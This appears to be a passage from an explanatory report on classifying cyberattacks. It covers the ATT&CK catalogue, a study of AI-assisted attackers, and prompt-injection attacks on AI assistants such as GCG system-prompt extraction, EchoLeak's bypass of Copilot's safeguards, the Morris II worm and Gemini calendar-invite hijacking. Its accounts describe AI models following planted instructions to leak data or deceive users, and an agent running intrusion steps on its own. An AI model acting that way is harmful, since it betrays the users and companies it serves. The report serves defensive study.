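|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
| Attacker groups | 174 | 178 |
| Campaigns | 56 | 57 |

The fifteen tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. *Lateral movement* means going from one machine to another inside a network.

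Both versions added entries on artificial intelligence. SCYTHE, a security company, lists "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services" among the new techniques in version 19, and also lists a campaign that an AI system orchestrated. Version 20 adds more techniques that target or use AI, and a campaign in which attackers broke into Mexican government systems with AI assistance. MITRE added all of these entries below the level of tactics. For example, an attacker who uses a language model to write a phishing email still has the goal of initial access.

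### Mistakes in mapping an attack

*Mapping* an attack means assigning its steps to entries in ATT&CK. The Enterprise list alone has more than 700 techniques and sub-techniques, so there are many ways to get a mapping wrong.

One mistake is to record more than the evidence supports. In the Target breach, the evidence supports only the tactic, lateral movement, since the attackers did reach the payment terminals. The technique should stay empty, because the attackers' use of the default account is only a theory. If an analyst enters "valid accounts" based on that theory, the next person who counts techniques will treat a guess as an observation.

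The opposite mistake is to stop after the first match. "The employee opened the attachment and the attacker gained control" describes several steps, and an analyst who writes only "phishing" omits the remote-control program and the flaw in the document viewer. The company might then buy a better mail filter without fixing the viewer.

Analysts can also identify attack techniques by matching words instead of actions. For example, they may see "PowerShell", a tool that administrators use every day, and record an attack technique without asking whether the attacker ran it. The ThreatForest system made the same error with many of its steps.

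Leaving out the tactic is a less obvious error. "Valid accounts" alone doesn't show whether the attacker was getting in or coming back. This matters to the company because changing the password prevents the intrusion only if it happens before the first login. After that, it may leave a back door in place.

Finally, analysts can mix versions of ATT&CK. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells users of its security product to find the rules they had labeled "Defense Evasion" and assign new labels. Version 19 also rearranged the technique "Impair Defenses". Anyone who compares a count from 2025 with one from late 2026 could conclude that Defense Evasion had disappeared.

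### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The largest mapping of AI-assisted attacks discussed here used the old labels. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic banned more accounts than these, but the study included only those with enough detail to map. Verizon's figures on 793 malicious users evidently come from an earlier version of this work that covered eleven months.

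They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and assigned them to entries in version 18. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 different techniques and all 14 tactics of that version. The median account used 16 techniques.

| Label in version 18 | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (tactic) | 84.4% |
| Develop capabilities, mostly writing malware | 69% |
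| Obfuscated files or information | 64.7% |
| Data from local system | 55.9% |
| Impair defenses | 54.9% |
| Lateral Movement (tactic) | 6.5% |

Version 18 counted both obfuscating files and impairing defenses as Defense Evasion, although attackers use the first to hide and the second to disable defenses. Since only 84.4 percent of the accounts used that tactic, at least 64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4 = 35.2 percent must have sought help with both techniques.

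Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use Claude to prepare an attack and few use it inside a victim's network. Lateral movement made up only 0.7 percent of the observations. That share depends partly on the catalogue, because a tactic with many techniques has more chances to appear. Defense Evasion, for example, had 64 techniques across MITRE's Enterprise and Mobile lists. Counting accounts avoids this problem, and lateral movement appeared in only 54 of 832 accounts. But an attacker may prepare with Claude and then carry out the rest of the attack with other tools, which Anthropic would not see.

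They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added these factors because multiplying them would make the score zero whenever one factor was zero. Someone who produced a self-spreading exploit while experimenting, for example, would then score zero for lack of malicious intent. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

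The 54 accounts that used lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This difference is hard to interpret because the score already includes impact and the model's contribution, and an account that asks for help inside a victim's network would tend to score high on both. The number of ATT&CK techniques an account used was a poor guide to its score, with a correlation of only 0.27. Some of the other comparisons rest on very few cases. For example, Guru and colleagues name remote services as one of the techniques typical of the highest-risk accounts, but fewer than 12 accounts used it.

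The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to this rise. They also say that the *number* of attackers using AI is growing, but their sample cannot show this. They chose accounts for the amount of detail available, so the sample was not meant to represent everyone who misused the model.

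Guru and colleagues' strongest criticism of ATT&CK concerns GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a spying group it described publicly in November 2025. The group had the maximum risk score of 100, but its 30 techniques in 13 tactics looked much like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group differed in having an AI agent carry out the steps. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security testing tools, and the agent ran them, examined the results and chose the next step itself. ATT&CK has labels for the steps but, according to Guru and colleagues, none for an agent that links them without a person. They want MITRE to add categories that apply across the existing tactics.

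Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) supports the opposite view. It describes ATT&CK as a record of behavior, not of tools, and says that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the actions stay the same. This is correct for someone writing a rule to detect a stolen password, since the login looks the same whether a person or a program enters it. Deciding how quickly a company must respond also requires accounting for the attacker's speed, because an agent that picks its next step in seconds leaves less time than Target had between its first alert and the loss of data.

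Howard and Longstaff's 1998 table can hold part of the missing information. In its tool column, GTG-1002's system would be an "autonomous agent" like the Morris worm, although the worm followed a fixed program and GTG-1002's system reasoned about what it found. An analyst could keep the existing tactics and add a column for who or what chose each step.

All 13,873 observations fitted an existing label, but that is weak evidence that ATT&CK covers what attackers do with AI. Guru and colleagues selected accounts they could map and extracted techniques for that purpose, so an activity without a label was unlikely to be recorded as an observation. They do not report whether a second coder would have assigned the same labels. The data are private, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how dangerous its models appear and how well its safeguards seem to work. Outside researchers would need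 at least a sample of the anonymized summaries to check the coding, and similar data from other AI companies to learn whether the pattern is specific to Claude.

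## Separating entry point, method and goal in attacks on language models

The attackers in Anthropic's study used a language model as a tool against other people's computers, but a model can also be the target. If a company's assistant can open customer records and send email, an attacker who controls the assistant has roughly the same access as one who has stolen an employee's account. The columns used for other attacks also work for attacks on models, but several common labels for these attacks do not fit into a single column.

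### Delivery methods and threats

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and proposed a taxonomy that separates how the attacker's instructions reach the model from the harm that follows. The taxonomy lists four delivery methods.

| Delivery method | How the instructions reach the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The application retrieves them | A web page that a search chatbot reads |
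| Active | The attacker sends them | An email that an assistant processes |
| User-driven | The attacker tricks the user into entering them | Text that the user copies from the attacker's website into a chatbot |
| Hidden | The attacker conceals them | Instructions inside an image, or in encoded form |

The first three categories are entry points. The fourth, "hidden", belongs in the method column because it describes concealment. An image with instructions hidden in it still has to arrive on a web page, in an email or through the user, so an analyst who had to choose only one of the four categories would fail to record either the route or the concealment.

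The harms are six threats. In the table, the last column gives the closest match in Howard and Longstaff's scheme.

| Threat | Example from Greshake and colleagues | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | A chatbot persuades a journalist to reveal a real name and passes it on | Result: disclosure of information |
| Fraud | A chatbot announces a gift card and asks the user to verify an account | Objective: financial gain |
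| Intrusion | A model fetches new commands from the attacker's server | Result: increased access |
| Malware | A mail assistant forwards the injected instructions to the user's contacts | Tool: autonomous agent |
| Manipulated content | A search chatbot gives false summaries | Result: corruption of information |
| Availability | A model has to finish a slow task before it answers | Result: denial of service |

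Four of the threats are technical results, while fraud is a purpose and malware is a means. An email that spreads from one assistant to the next and collects personal data would therefore count as both malware and information gathering.

Greshake and colleagues classified attacks by threat rather than technique so that the taxonomy would still apply when techniques and models improved. This is a good reason, because disclosing a customer file does the same harm whatever wording the attacker used. But a company can't tell from a list of threats which route to protect, so it also needs a list of delivery methods.

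They tested the attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and chat applications they had built themselves with simulated search, email and memory. They showed that the attacks were possible but did not report how often they succeeded. The attack on Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

The entry point could change the outcome even when the method stayed the same. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but the model followed such text when it came from a web page. Microsoft had evidently filtered what users typed but not the text from web pages.

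The model also chose part of the method. In the test with the journalist, the injected text instructed the chatbot to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. The chatbot asked about the user's plans for the next day, then about work, and later offered a link to a supposedly exclusive community. An analyst could record this as social engineering and use the extra column suggested for GTG-1002 to show who or what chose each step.

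### One optimizer, several results

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) kept the method nearly constant and varied the goal. They used GCG, an existing program that searches for text that makes a model produce a chosen output. They ran most of their tests on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a small model Meta released in 2023, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

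The search works on *tokens*, which are the words, parts of words and symbols that a model processes as single units. The attacker picks a target output, such as a sentence promising a refund, and reserves space in the user's message for a string of, say, 64 tokens. The program measures how probable the target is after the current string. It then uses the model's internal values to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would make the target more probable. It tests a sample of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

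With up to 256 candidates for each of 64 positions, a round has up to 64 × 256 = 16,384 possible single replacements. The program tests 512 of them per round, for a total of 256,000 to about 1.5 million tests over 500 to 3,000 rounds. The finished string usually looks like gibberish to a person. To get a string that would extract any system prompt, Geiping and colleagues ran the search on a collection of system prompts and then tested the string on others.

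| Chosen output | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The system prompt, which the model had instructions to keep secret | 90.4% |
| The system prompt, with a command to email it to the attacker | 54.7% |
| A promise of a refund, which the model had instructions never to give | 100% |
| An extremely long reply | 6,019 tokens on average, up from 128 |

The refund came from a simulated chatbot for a car dealer. Its instructions stated that its answers were legally binding, and the "customer" wanted a refund for a $100,000 Honda Civic. To produce long replies, the attack aimed to make the model repeat a greeting 24 times. The model began to repeat the greeting, then produced gibberish and did not stop. Geiping and colleagues point out that the developer could have prevented this with a stricter limit on reply length. In another test, strings of only 16 tokens made the model end the conversation immediately.

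All of these outputs are unauthorized results, and the same result can serve different goals. A competitor might use the system prompt to copy the application, while another attacker might use it to prepare a further attack.

Each percentage is the average share of the target text that appeared in a reply, based on 50 replies that Geiping and colleagues generated for each string. This differs from the usual attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. A score of 90 percent could mean that 45 replies contained the whole system prompt and five contained none of it, or that every reply contained nine tenths of it. The two measures agree for the refund, because a score of 100 percent means that the whole sentence appeared in every reply.

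They also restricted the characters that the program could use, and still extracted the system prompt from the same model.

| Characters allowed in the string | Score for extraction |
|---|---|
| Standard keyboard characters (ASCII), two strings | 69% and 73% |
| No letters | 80% |
| Non-Latin characters | 82% |
| Chinese characters | 63% |

A filter that looks for suspicious English phrases would miss most of these strings. But they all came from one optimizer, targeted one model and would arrive through the same chat window. They are variants of a single method, and a defense against optimized strings in general might stop them all. Treating them as independent paths in an attack tree would overestimate the attacker's chances.

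A very different method can reach the same result. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that researchers used a small set of fixed requests in ordinary language to extract more than 60 percent of the prompts for certain combinations of model and data. This attack needs no optimizer and no knowledge of the model's internals.

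Not every method works for every result. With no letters allowed, the best refund string that Geiping and colleagues list scored only 9.75 percent, compared with 80 percent for extraction. These are single strings, so the exact gap means little, but an analyst can't count the working combinations by multiplying the number of methods by the number of results.

GCG requires *white-box access*, meaning the attacker has the model's internal values. Anyone can get these for a model that its developer has published. The attacker can run the search on a private copy and then enter the finished string in a company's chat window. White-box access is therefore needed to prepare the attack but is not an entry point to the company's system. If a model's internals are secret, the attacker can develop strings on several published models and hope they also work on the secret one. Geiping and colleagues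 cite earlier work in which this succeeded, though it takes much more computing.

In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues concluded that current models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection. This is a general judgment about many attacks, so it doesn't update the 2024 percentages. Newer models may well resist Geiping's strings and still be vulnerable to others. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that tests can underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve, and that a new attack may invalidate earlier test results.

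### How NIST, OWASP and ATLAS use the columns

Vassilev and colleagues come closest to separate columns. Their taxonomy starts with what the attacker wants to violate, which can be availability, integrity, privacy or the owner's restrictions on misuse. It then asks what the attacker must be able to control, and lists four such capabilities:

- training data control: adding or changing some of the material from which the model learns
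- model control: changing the model itself, for example through a service for further training
- resource control: changing documents or web pages that the model will read in use
- query access: sending the model input

In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker's capabilities correspond roughly to entry points. The attacker uses a capability to carry out a type of attack, such as indirect prompt injection, in order to cause a violation. The taxonomy lists some types of attack several times because the same technique can serve different goals. Direct prompting can enable misuse, reveal private information or manipulate an agent's use of its tools. Indirect prompt injection can violate availability, integrity or privacy.

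Besides optimization, they describe a method in which one model writes attacks on another and a third judges the results. They divide hand-written jailbreaks into two families. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by assigning it a role. Others put a request into a form the model understands but its safety training hardly covered, such as a code or a less common language.

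The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP (2026), instead ranks risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, to help developers and security staff set priorities. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, rights or independence than it needs). Supply chain risks are fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, unbounded consumption (a lack of limits on use) sixth, and misinformation seventh. The last three are the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which software stores text for searching), and improper handling of the model's output.

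MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, it groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's purpose at each step. OWASP's list refers to both NIST and ATLAS, so an analyst can look up related entries in all three.

| Column | NIST | OWASP | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The four capabilities | Supply chain risks | Techniques under Initial Access |
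| Vulnerability | Discussed, but not a separate level | Excessive agency, unbounded consumption, vector and embedding weaknesses, improper output handling | Not a separate level |
| Method | Types of attack and techniques | Prompt injection, data and model poisoning | Techniques under the other tactics |
| Unauthorized result | Violations of availability, integrity, privacy and restrictions on misuse | Sensitive information disclosure, hidden context exposure, misinformation | Partly covered by Exfiltration and Impact |
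| Final goal | None | None | None |

The placement of OWASP's categories is approximate. Supply chain risks, for example, include both a route (a compromised supplier) and a weakness (relying on that supplier without checks). None of the three schemes has a category for the final goal. The attacker's goals in NIST's scheme are mostly unauthorized results in the sense used here. If two attackers both compromise privacy, one may want money and the other political information.

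The mixture in OWASP's list is harmless in a checklist, since a developer should deal with all ten risks anyway, but it causes trouble when somebody counts incidents. Suppose an email contains instructions that make an assistant send the customer file to an outsider. This incident involves prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. If a database allows only one category per incident, the person recording it has to choose one of these risks and leave out the other two.

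This may help to explain a finding reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*: practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but an injection is also harder to see than its consequences. A company may notice that a file has leaked but never find the sentence in an old email that caused the leak.

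In an OWASP press release about the list (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that experts and incident records agree most clearly on excessive agency, which now ranks third. He adds that this failure "shows up in what it does", which fits the view that incident records are more likely to capture visible effects. If the database had separate fields for entry point, method and result, as VERIS does, and investigators looked for injections, it could show how many of the disclosures began with one.

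### Labels that fit more than one column

*Prompt injection* can look like an entry point or a method. Greshake and colleagues call indirect prompt injection an attack vector, and Infosecurity Magazine calls prompt injection a vector to other harms. Both use "vector" in the wide sense. In the narrow sense, the vector is the entry point, here the email or web page, and injection is the method. An analyst who lists "prompt injection" as the entry point can't tell a manager whether the risk comes from the company's email or its employees' web searches.

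The magazine's description of OWASP's category also includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behavior in a way the developer did not intend. If an employee pastes in a contract and the model treats one of its clauses as a command, that is prompt injection by this description, but it is not an attack as Howard and Longstaff define one, because nobody was trying to achieve an unauthorized result.

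It is unclear whether *jailbreak* refers to a method or a goal. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak by its aim of getting around restrictions on the model's output, but elsewhere they list jailbreaking as one technique for making a model do its main task wrongly. Greshake and colleagues used it as a technique to get Bing Chat to give false summaries. The jailbreak is the goal for someone who only wants to prove that the model can be made to break its rules, but it is a step for a criminal who wants the model to write a fraudulent letter to get a victim's money. It therefore makes sense to record the jailbreak as a method in every case and leave the goal open until there is evidence for it.

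*Poisoning* is the most ambiguous of the three terms. It can refer to an entry point: training datasets often consist of lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the domains behind them and replace the content. A model that ends up with a hidden flaw, such as a trigger phrase that works as a jailbreak whenever somebody enters it, is also called poisoned. "Poisoning" can also refer to planting documents in a collection that a finished model searches, which Vassilev and colleagues count as a form of indirect prompt injection. Here the attacker has not touched the training data or the model.

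Howard and Longstaff's scheme can represent a poisoned model if the analyst records two attacks. In the first, the attacker changes the training data, and the result is corruption of information. In the second, somebody uses the trigger phrase, and the corrupted model is the vulnerability. The two attacks may be months apart, and different people may carry them out. Replacing the model would stop the second attack but would not keep the attacker from poisoning the next one.

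### Instructions and data in the same text

Direct injection, indirect injection and many jailbreaks all exploit the model's lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The software can mark which is which, but the marks are also text. Some of the strings that Geiping and colleagues found contain imitations of these marks or leave a bracket open. The model then completed the user's text as if it were its own, closed the bracket, and often went back to behaving normally.

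In Howard and Longstaff's scheme, this is a design vulnerability, not a programming error. Leaving web pages unfiltered in Bing Chat was a smaller, additional mistake. Microsoft could apply the same filter to web pages as to typed input, but the model would still have no reliable way to recognize instructions that the filter let through.

This is also why blocking a particular wording helps so little. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack to avoid a list of forbidden phrases. Repairing a programming error in a document viewer stops every attack that depends on that error, but an attacker can get around a blocked sentence by writing another with the same meaning.

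### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

NIST's comparison with SQL injection is correct about the cause, since in both cases the system treats data as an instruction. In David C's example, a program uses a language model to assess job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in a résumé telling the model to approve the application.

The comparison fails for the remedy. A database can process a *parameterized query*, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a gap for what a website visitor enters, such as a name. The database treats whatever the visitor types as a value, so if someone enters a command to delete all records, it only searches for a customer with that name. The programmer does not have to foresee the wording of an attack, because the database handles commands and values differently.

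A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. The two flaws would also have different entries in the older scheme. SQL injection is normally an implementation vulnerability, because a safe design exists and the programmer failed to use it. No equivalent safe design exists within the model for prompt injection.

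His argument is strongest as a claim about guarantees. Next-token prediction doesn't force a model to treat all text alike. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over the content of an email, and it may then ignore most injected instructions. But this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for exceptions. Geiping and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, any behavior the model gives a nonzero probability can be produced by some sufficiently long input. The proof does not show that an attacker could find such an input, or that it would fit in the context window. Still, it is a reason to doubt that training alone could ever provide the certainty of a parameterized query.

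David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. The mail assistant fits this description because it can open the customer records and an outsider can't. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so a company has to assume that some attempts will succeed and limit what they can achieve. In the worst case, an attacker can do as much damage through an assistant as with direct access to its tools.

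The history of SQL injection is another reason for concern. Attackers had known the technique since the 1990s, but David C puts its peak at around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer default settings. Companies are now adding language models to their software at a similar stage, but they have no remedy as good as the one programmers eventually adopted for databases.

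### Three ways to the customer file through a mail assistant

Suppose the company with the customer file has an assistant that reads employees' email, searches the web, looks up customer records and sends messages. The attacker has at least three ways to place instructions where the assistant will process them.

| | Email | Web page | Pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A message to an employee | A page that the assistant reads to answer a question | Text that an employee copies from the attacker's website |
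| Delivery method (Greshake and colleagues) | Active | Passive | User-driven |
| Capability (Vassilev and colleagues) | Resource control | Resource control | Unclear |
| What starts the attack | The assistant processes new mail | An employee asks about a certain topic | The employee pastes the text into the assistant |

The remaining columns can be the same for all three. The assistant looks up the file and sends it to an outside address, the unauthorized result is disclosure of information, and the goal is a copy of the file. The attacker can choose who receives the email, but has to wait for someone to ask a question that leads the assistant to the web page. A mail filter could affect only the first route.

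The pasted text is hard to classify as direct or indirect. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when a third party manipulates material that the system takes in. Here the main user is the employee, who enters the text but is a victim of the attack. Indirect is the better label, because the attacker never uses the assistant and the instructions come from outside. The company should still record the entry point separately, since a filter on web pages and incoming mail would not check what employees enter.

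In Howard and Longstaff's columns, this again has to be entered as two attacks. In the first, the attacker gains use of the assistant's rights. The vulnerability is design, the target is a process and the result is increased access. The tool is probably a script or program, although here it is a paragraph of ordinary English. No entry for the action fits well. "Spoof" fits if the text is written to look as if it came from the employee, and "bypass" fits if it only gets past the developer's instructions.

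The second attack, copying the file, has the same entries as in the phishing case, because one account can again open every customer record. The company would have had this weakness even without a language model.

In all three cases, the server's log shows the assistant opening a record it is allowed to open. An investigator who starts from the missing file can therefore identify the result and the second attack fairly easily. To find the entry point, the investigator needs a saved copy of the text the assistant had in its context when it opened the record.

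## Tracing a multi-step attack on a language-model application

When the attacker steals the customer file through the mail assistant, the whole attack happens within one answer. In longer attacks, planted instructions can stay in an assistant's memory, spread to other users by email, or make the assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's server.

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide multi-step attacks on language-model applications into stages, much as Hutchins and colleagues did for computer intrusions in 2011. They use *promptware* to mean any text, image or sound that someone gives such an application in order to misuse its permissions, and they regard it as a new class of malware. They think "prompt injection" is a poor name for the whole attack because it describes only the beginning. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also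 called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, call the usual discussion of these attacks "dangerously myopic" for the same reason.

### The seven stages of promptware

The first version of the chain, from January 2026, had five stages. A revised version adds reconnaissance and makes command and control a separate stage. Nassi and colleagues applied it to 36 published studies and incidents. In the table, the comparison with the 2011 chain is approximate, and the last column counts the cases in which they found each stage.

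| Stage | What it means for a model | Closest stage in the 2011 chain | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's context | Delivery | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or the application's safeguards should prevent | Exploitation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out for the attacker which data and tools it can reach | None after entry | 1 |
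| Persistence | The instructions stay in stored material and take effect again later | Installation | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | None | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets data, money or some other effect | Actions on objective | 36 |

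The attacker gains *initial access* through direct or indirect prompt injection. One poisoned web page can reach every user whose assistant reads it, so the attacker's work does not grow with the number of victims.

*Privilege escalation* usually means a jailbreak. An attacker can skip this step if the model would carry out the requested action anyway, as with the customer file.

*Persistence* has two forms. In the retrieval-dependent form, the instructions sit in an email, a document or a calendar entry and take effect only when the application retrieves it. Retrieval becomes less likely as newer items displace that item in the search results. In the retrieval-independent form, the instructions get into the assistant's long-term memory, which the software adds to every conversation. A researcher demonstrated this in 2024 with a shared document. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarize it,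 the model saved the attacker's text as a memory.

*Command and control* requires persistence and an application that reads from the Internet. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it fetch instructions from a page on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker could change those instructions at any time. In several other cases, an agent installed a conventional remote-control program. Nassi and colleagues do not count these cases as command and control because the program runs outside the model.

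The best-known example of *lateral movement* is Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024. Its instructions arrive in an email and make the recipient's assistant copy them into the emails it drafts, so the next recipient's assistant may pass them on too.

*Actions on objective* depend on what the application is allowed to do. The most common action is copying data out. If an agent can run code, the attacker can start an ordinary intrusion from there. The whole promptware chain may then be only the first step of a second attack, as the theft of Fazio's password was in the Target breach.

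### Differences from the classical chain

In the 2011 chain, the attacker researches the target before sending anything. In the promptware chain, reconnaissance comes after entry, when the attacker uses the injected prompt to make the model describe its surroundings. This is useful to an attacker who poisons a web page without knowing which assistant will read it. But only one of the 36 cases, a demonstration from August 2024, included this step. In most of the others, the attacker already knew the product and wrote the prompt for it. The promptware chain has no stage for this preparation, which the 2011 chain would count as reconnaissance.

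The promptware chain also has no stage for evasion, because attackers may have to avoid detection at every step. They can disguise the text to get it past a filter, hide the outgoing data, and keep the assistant from naming its source. A company therefore needs ways to detect the attack at several stages.

The outcome is not deterministic either. The same email may work on Monday and fail on Tuesday because the application did not retrieve it or the model did not follow it. This doesn't necessarily protect the victim, because each question the employee asks the assistant can give the same email another chance to work. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that, for any one question, the application retrieves the email and the model follows it. If the employee asks 20 questions in a week, and the chances are independent, the probability that the attack succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈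 0.64.

Repeating an attack is even easier when the attacker can write to the system directly. In November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency after 481 earlier attempts had failed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is a chain of flaws that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025) gives the company's own account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study that relies on it. The case study describes an attacker who wants internal information but has no access to Copilot and can only send an email to an employee who uses it.

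The email contained ordinary text and no malware. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as possibly relevant. An email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim's researchers wrote a long one with sections on many personnel matters and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot then had to take the most sensitive information from its context and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker. Any request for that address would record the information in the attacker's server log.

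Several safeguards stood in the way.

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to a human employee and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The link had a less common format that the filter missed |
| The employee, who might not click the link | Copilot produced an image, which the browser loads without a click |
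| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address |
| Copilot's habit of naming its sources | The email asked the reader not to refer to it |

The researchers built the attack in steps, and the earlier versions also worked. One required the employee to click a link. Another sent the data out through Microsoft's SharePoint service, but the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. In an attack tree, the three versions would be branches that share the email and the link format and differ only at the end. The last version is called "zero-click" because the employee clicks nothing, though someone still has to ask Copilot a question.

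The attack was a demonstration, and its result was disclosure of information. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its servers in May, and both made it public on June 11. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers could hardly have checked for themselves whether the flaw had been exploited, because the answer did not name the email and the outgoing request went to a Microsoft address.

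*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score is usual for a network flaw that only discloses data. Such a flaw can't score above 8.6 even if its effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, so Microsoft must have counted some further harm. But Microsoft's official description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, mentions only disclosure.

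Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection that attackers could use to take real data from a production system. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes EchoLeak in a blog post as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on another company's product, followed EchoLeak.

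| Attack | Product | How the data left | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's attack | Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user clicked a link containing invisible characters | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | The browser loaded an image through a Microsoft service | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT's Deep Research, connected to Gmail | The research agent visited the attacker's address itself | August 2025 |

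All three attacks begin with an email and end by disclosing private data. Microsoft closed the first path, but within a year researchers found another through the same product. In ShadowLeak, the request came from the provider's servers rather than the user's browser, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have seen it.

### Calendar invitations to Google's assistant

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations. The attacker only has to send an invitation or an email with instructions in the subject line. The researchers wanted to disprove the belief that such attacks require expensive hardware, knowledge of a model's internals or training in machine learning.

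In one demonstration, the victim asks the assistant about upcoming events, and the assistant reads the title of the attacker's invitation along with the other event titles. The title contains instructions for the assistant to take on a new role as an agent that opens links, but to wait until the victim writes something like "thanks". When the victim does so, the assistant opens a link that starts Zoom, and the attacker can watch the victim.

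The delay can get around limits that developers place on the tools a model may use while it is processing text from an untrusted source. If the model acts only after the user's next message, the tool call happens in a later round of processing, when those limits may no longer apply. The user also seems to have triggered the action, which makes the cause harder to find afterwards.

The same kind of invitation could have very different results. On their website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair list nine:

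- producing abusive text
- sending spam
- deleting calendar events
- opening the windows of an apartment
- switching on the boiler
- turning off the lights
- streaming video of the user
- copying the user's emails
- finding out where the user is

Among Howard and Longstaff's five results, exposing video, emails or location counts as disclosure of information, and deleting an event counts as corruption of information. Opening a window does not fit any of the five well, because Howard and Longstaff wrote about computers that did not control equipment in apartments.

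Android Authority reports 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and mobile versions and Google Assistant, presumably because some of the nine results worked in more than one of these products. The researchers told Google in February 2025, worked with it on fixes, and presented the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. These attacks were also demonstrations. According to Particle.news' *Google Reinforces Gemini Defenses After Calendar Invite Promptware Attack*, Google added classifiers to detect suspicious prompts, began filtering output and web addresses, and now asks users to confirm sensitive actions.

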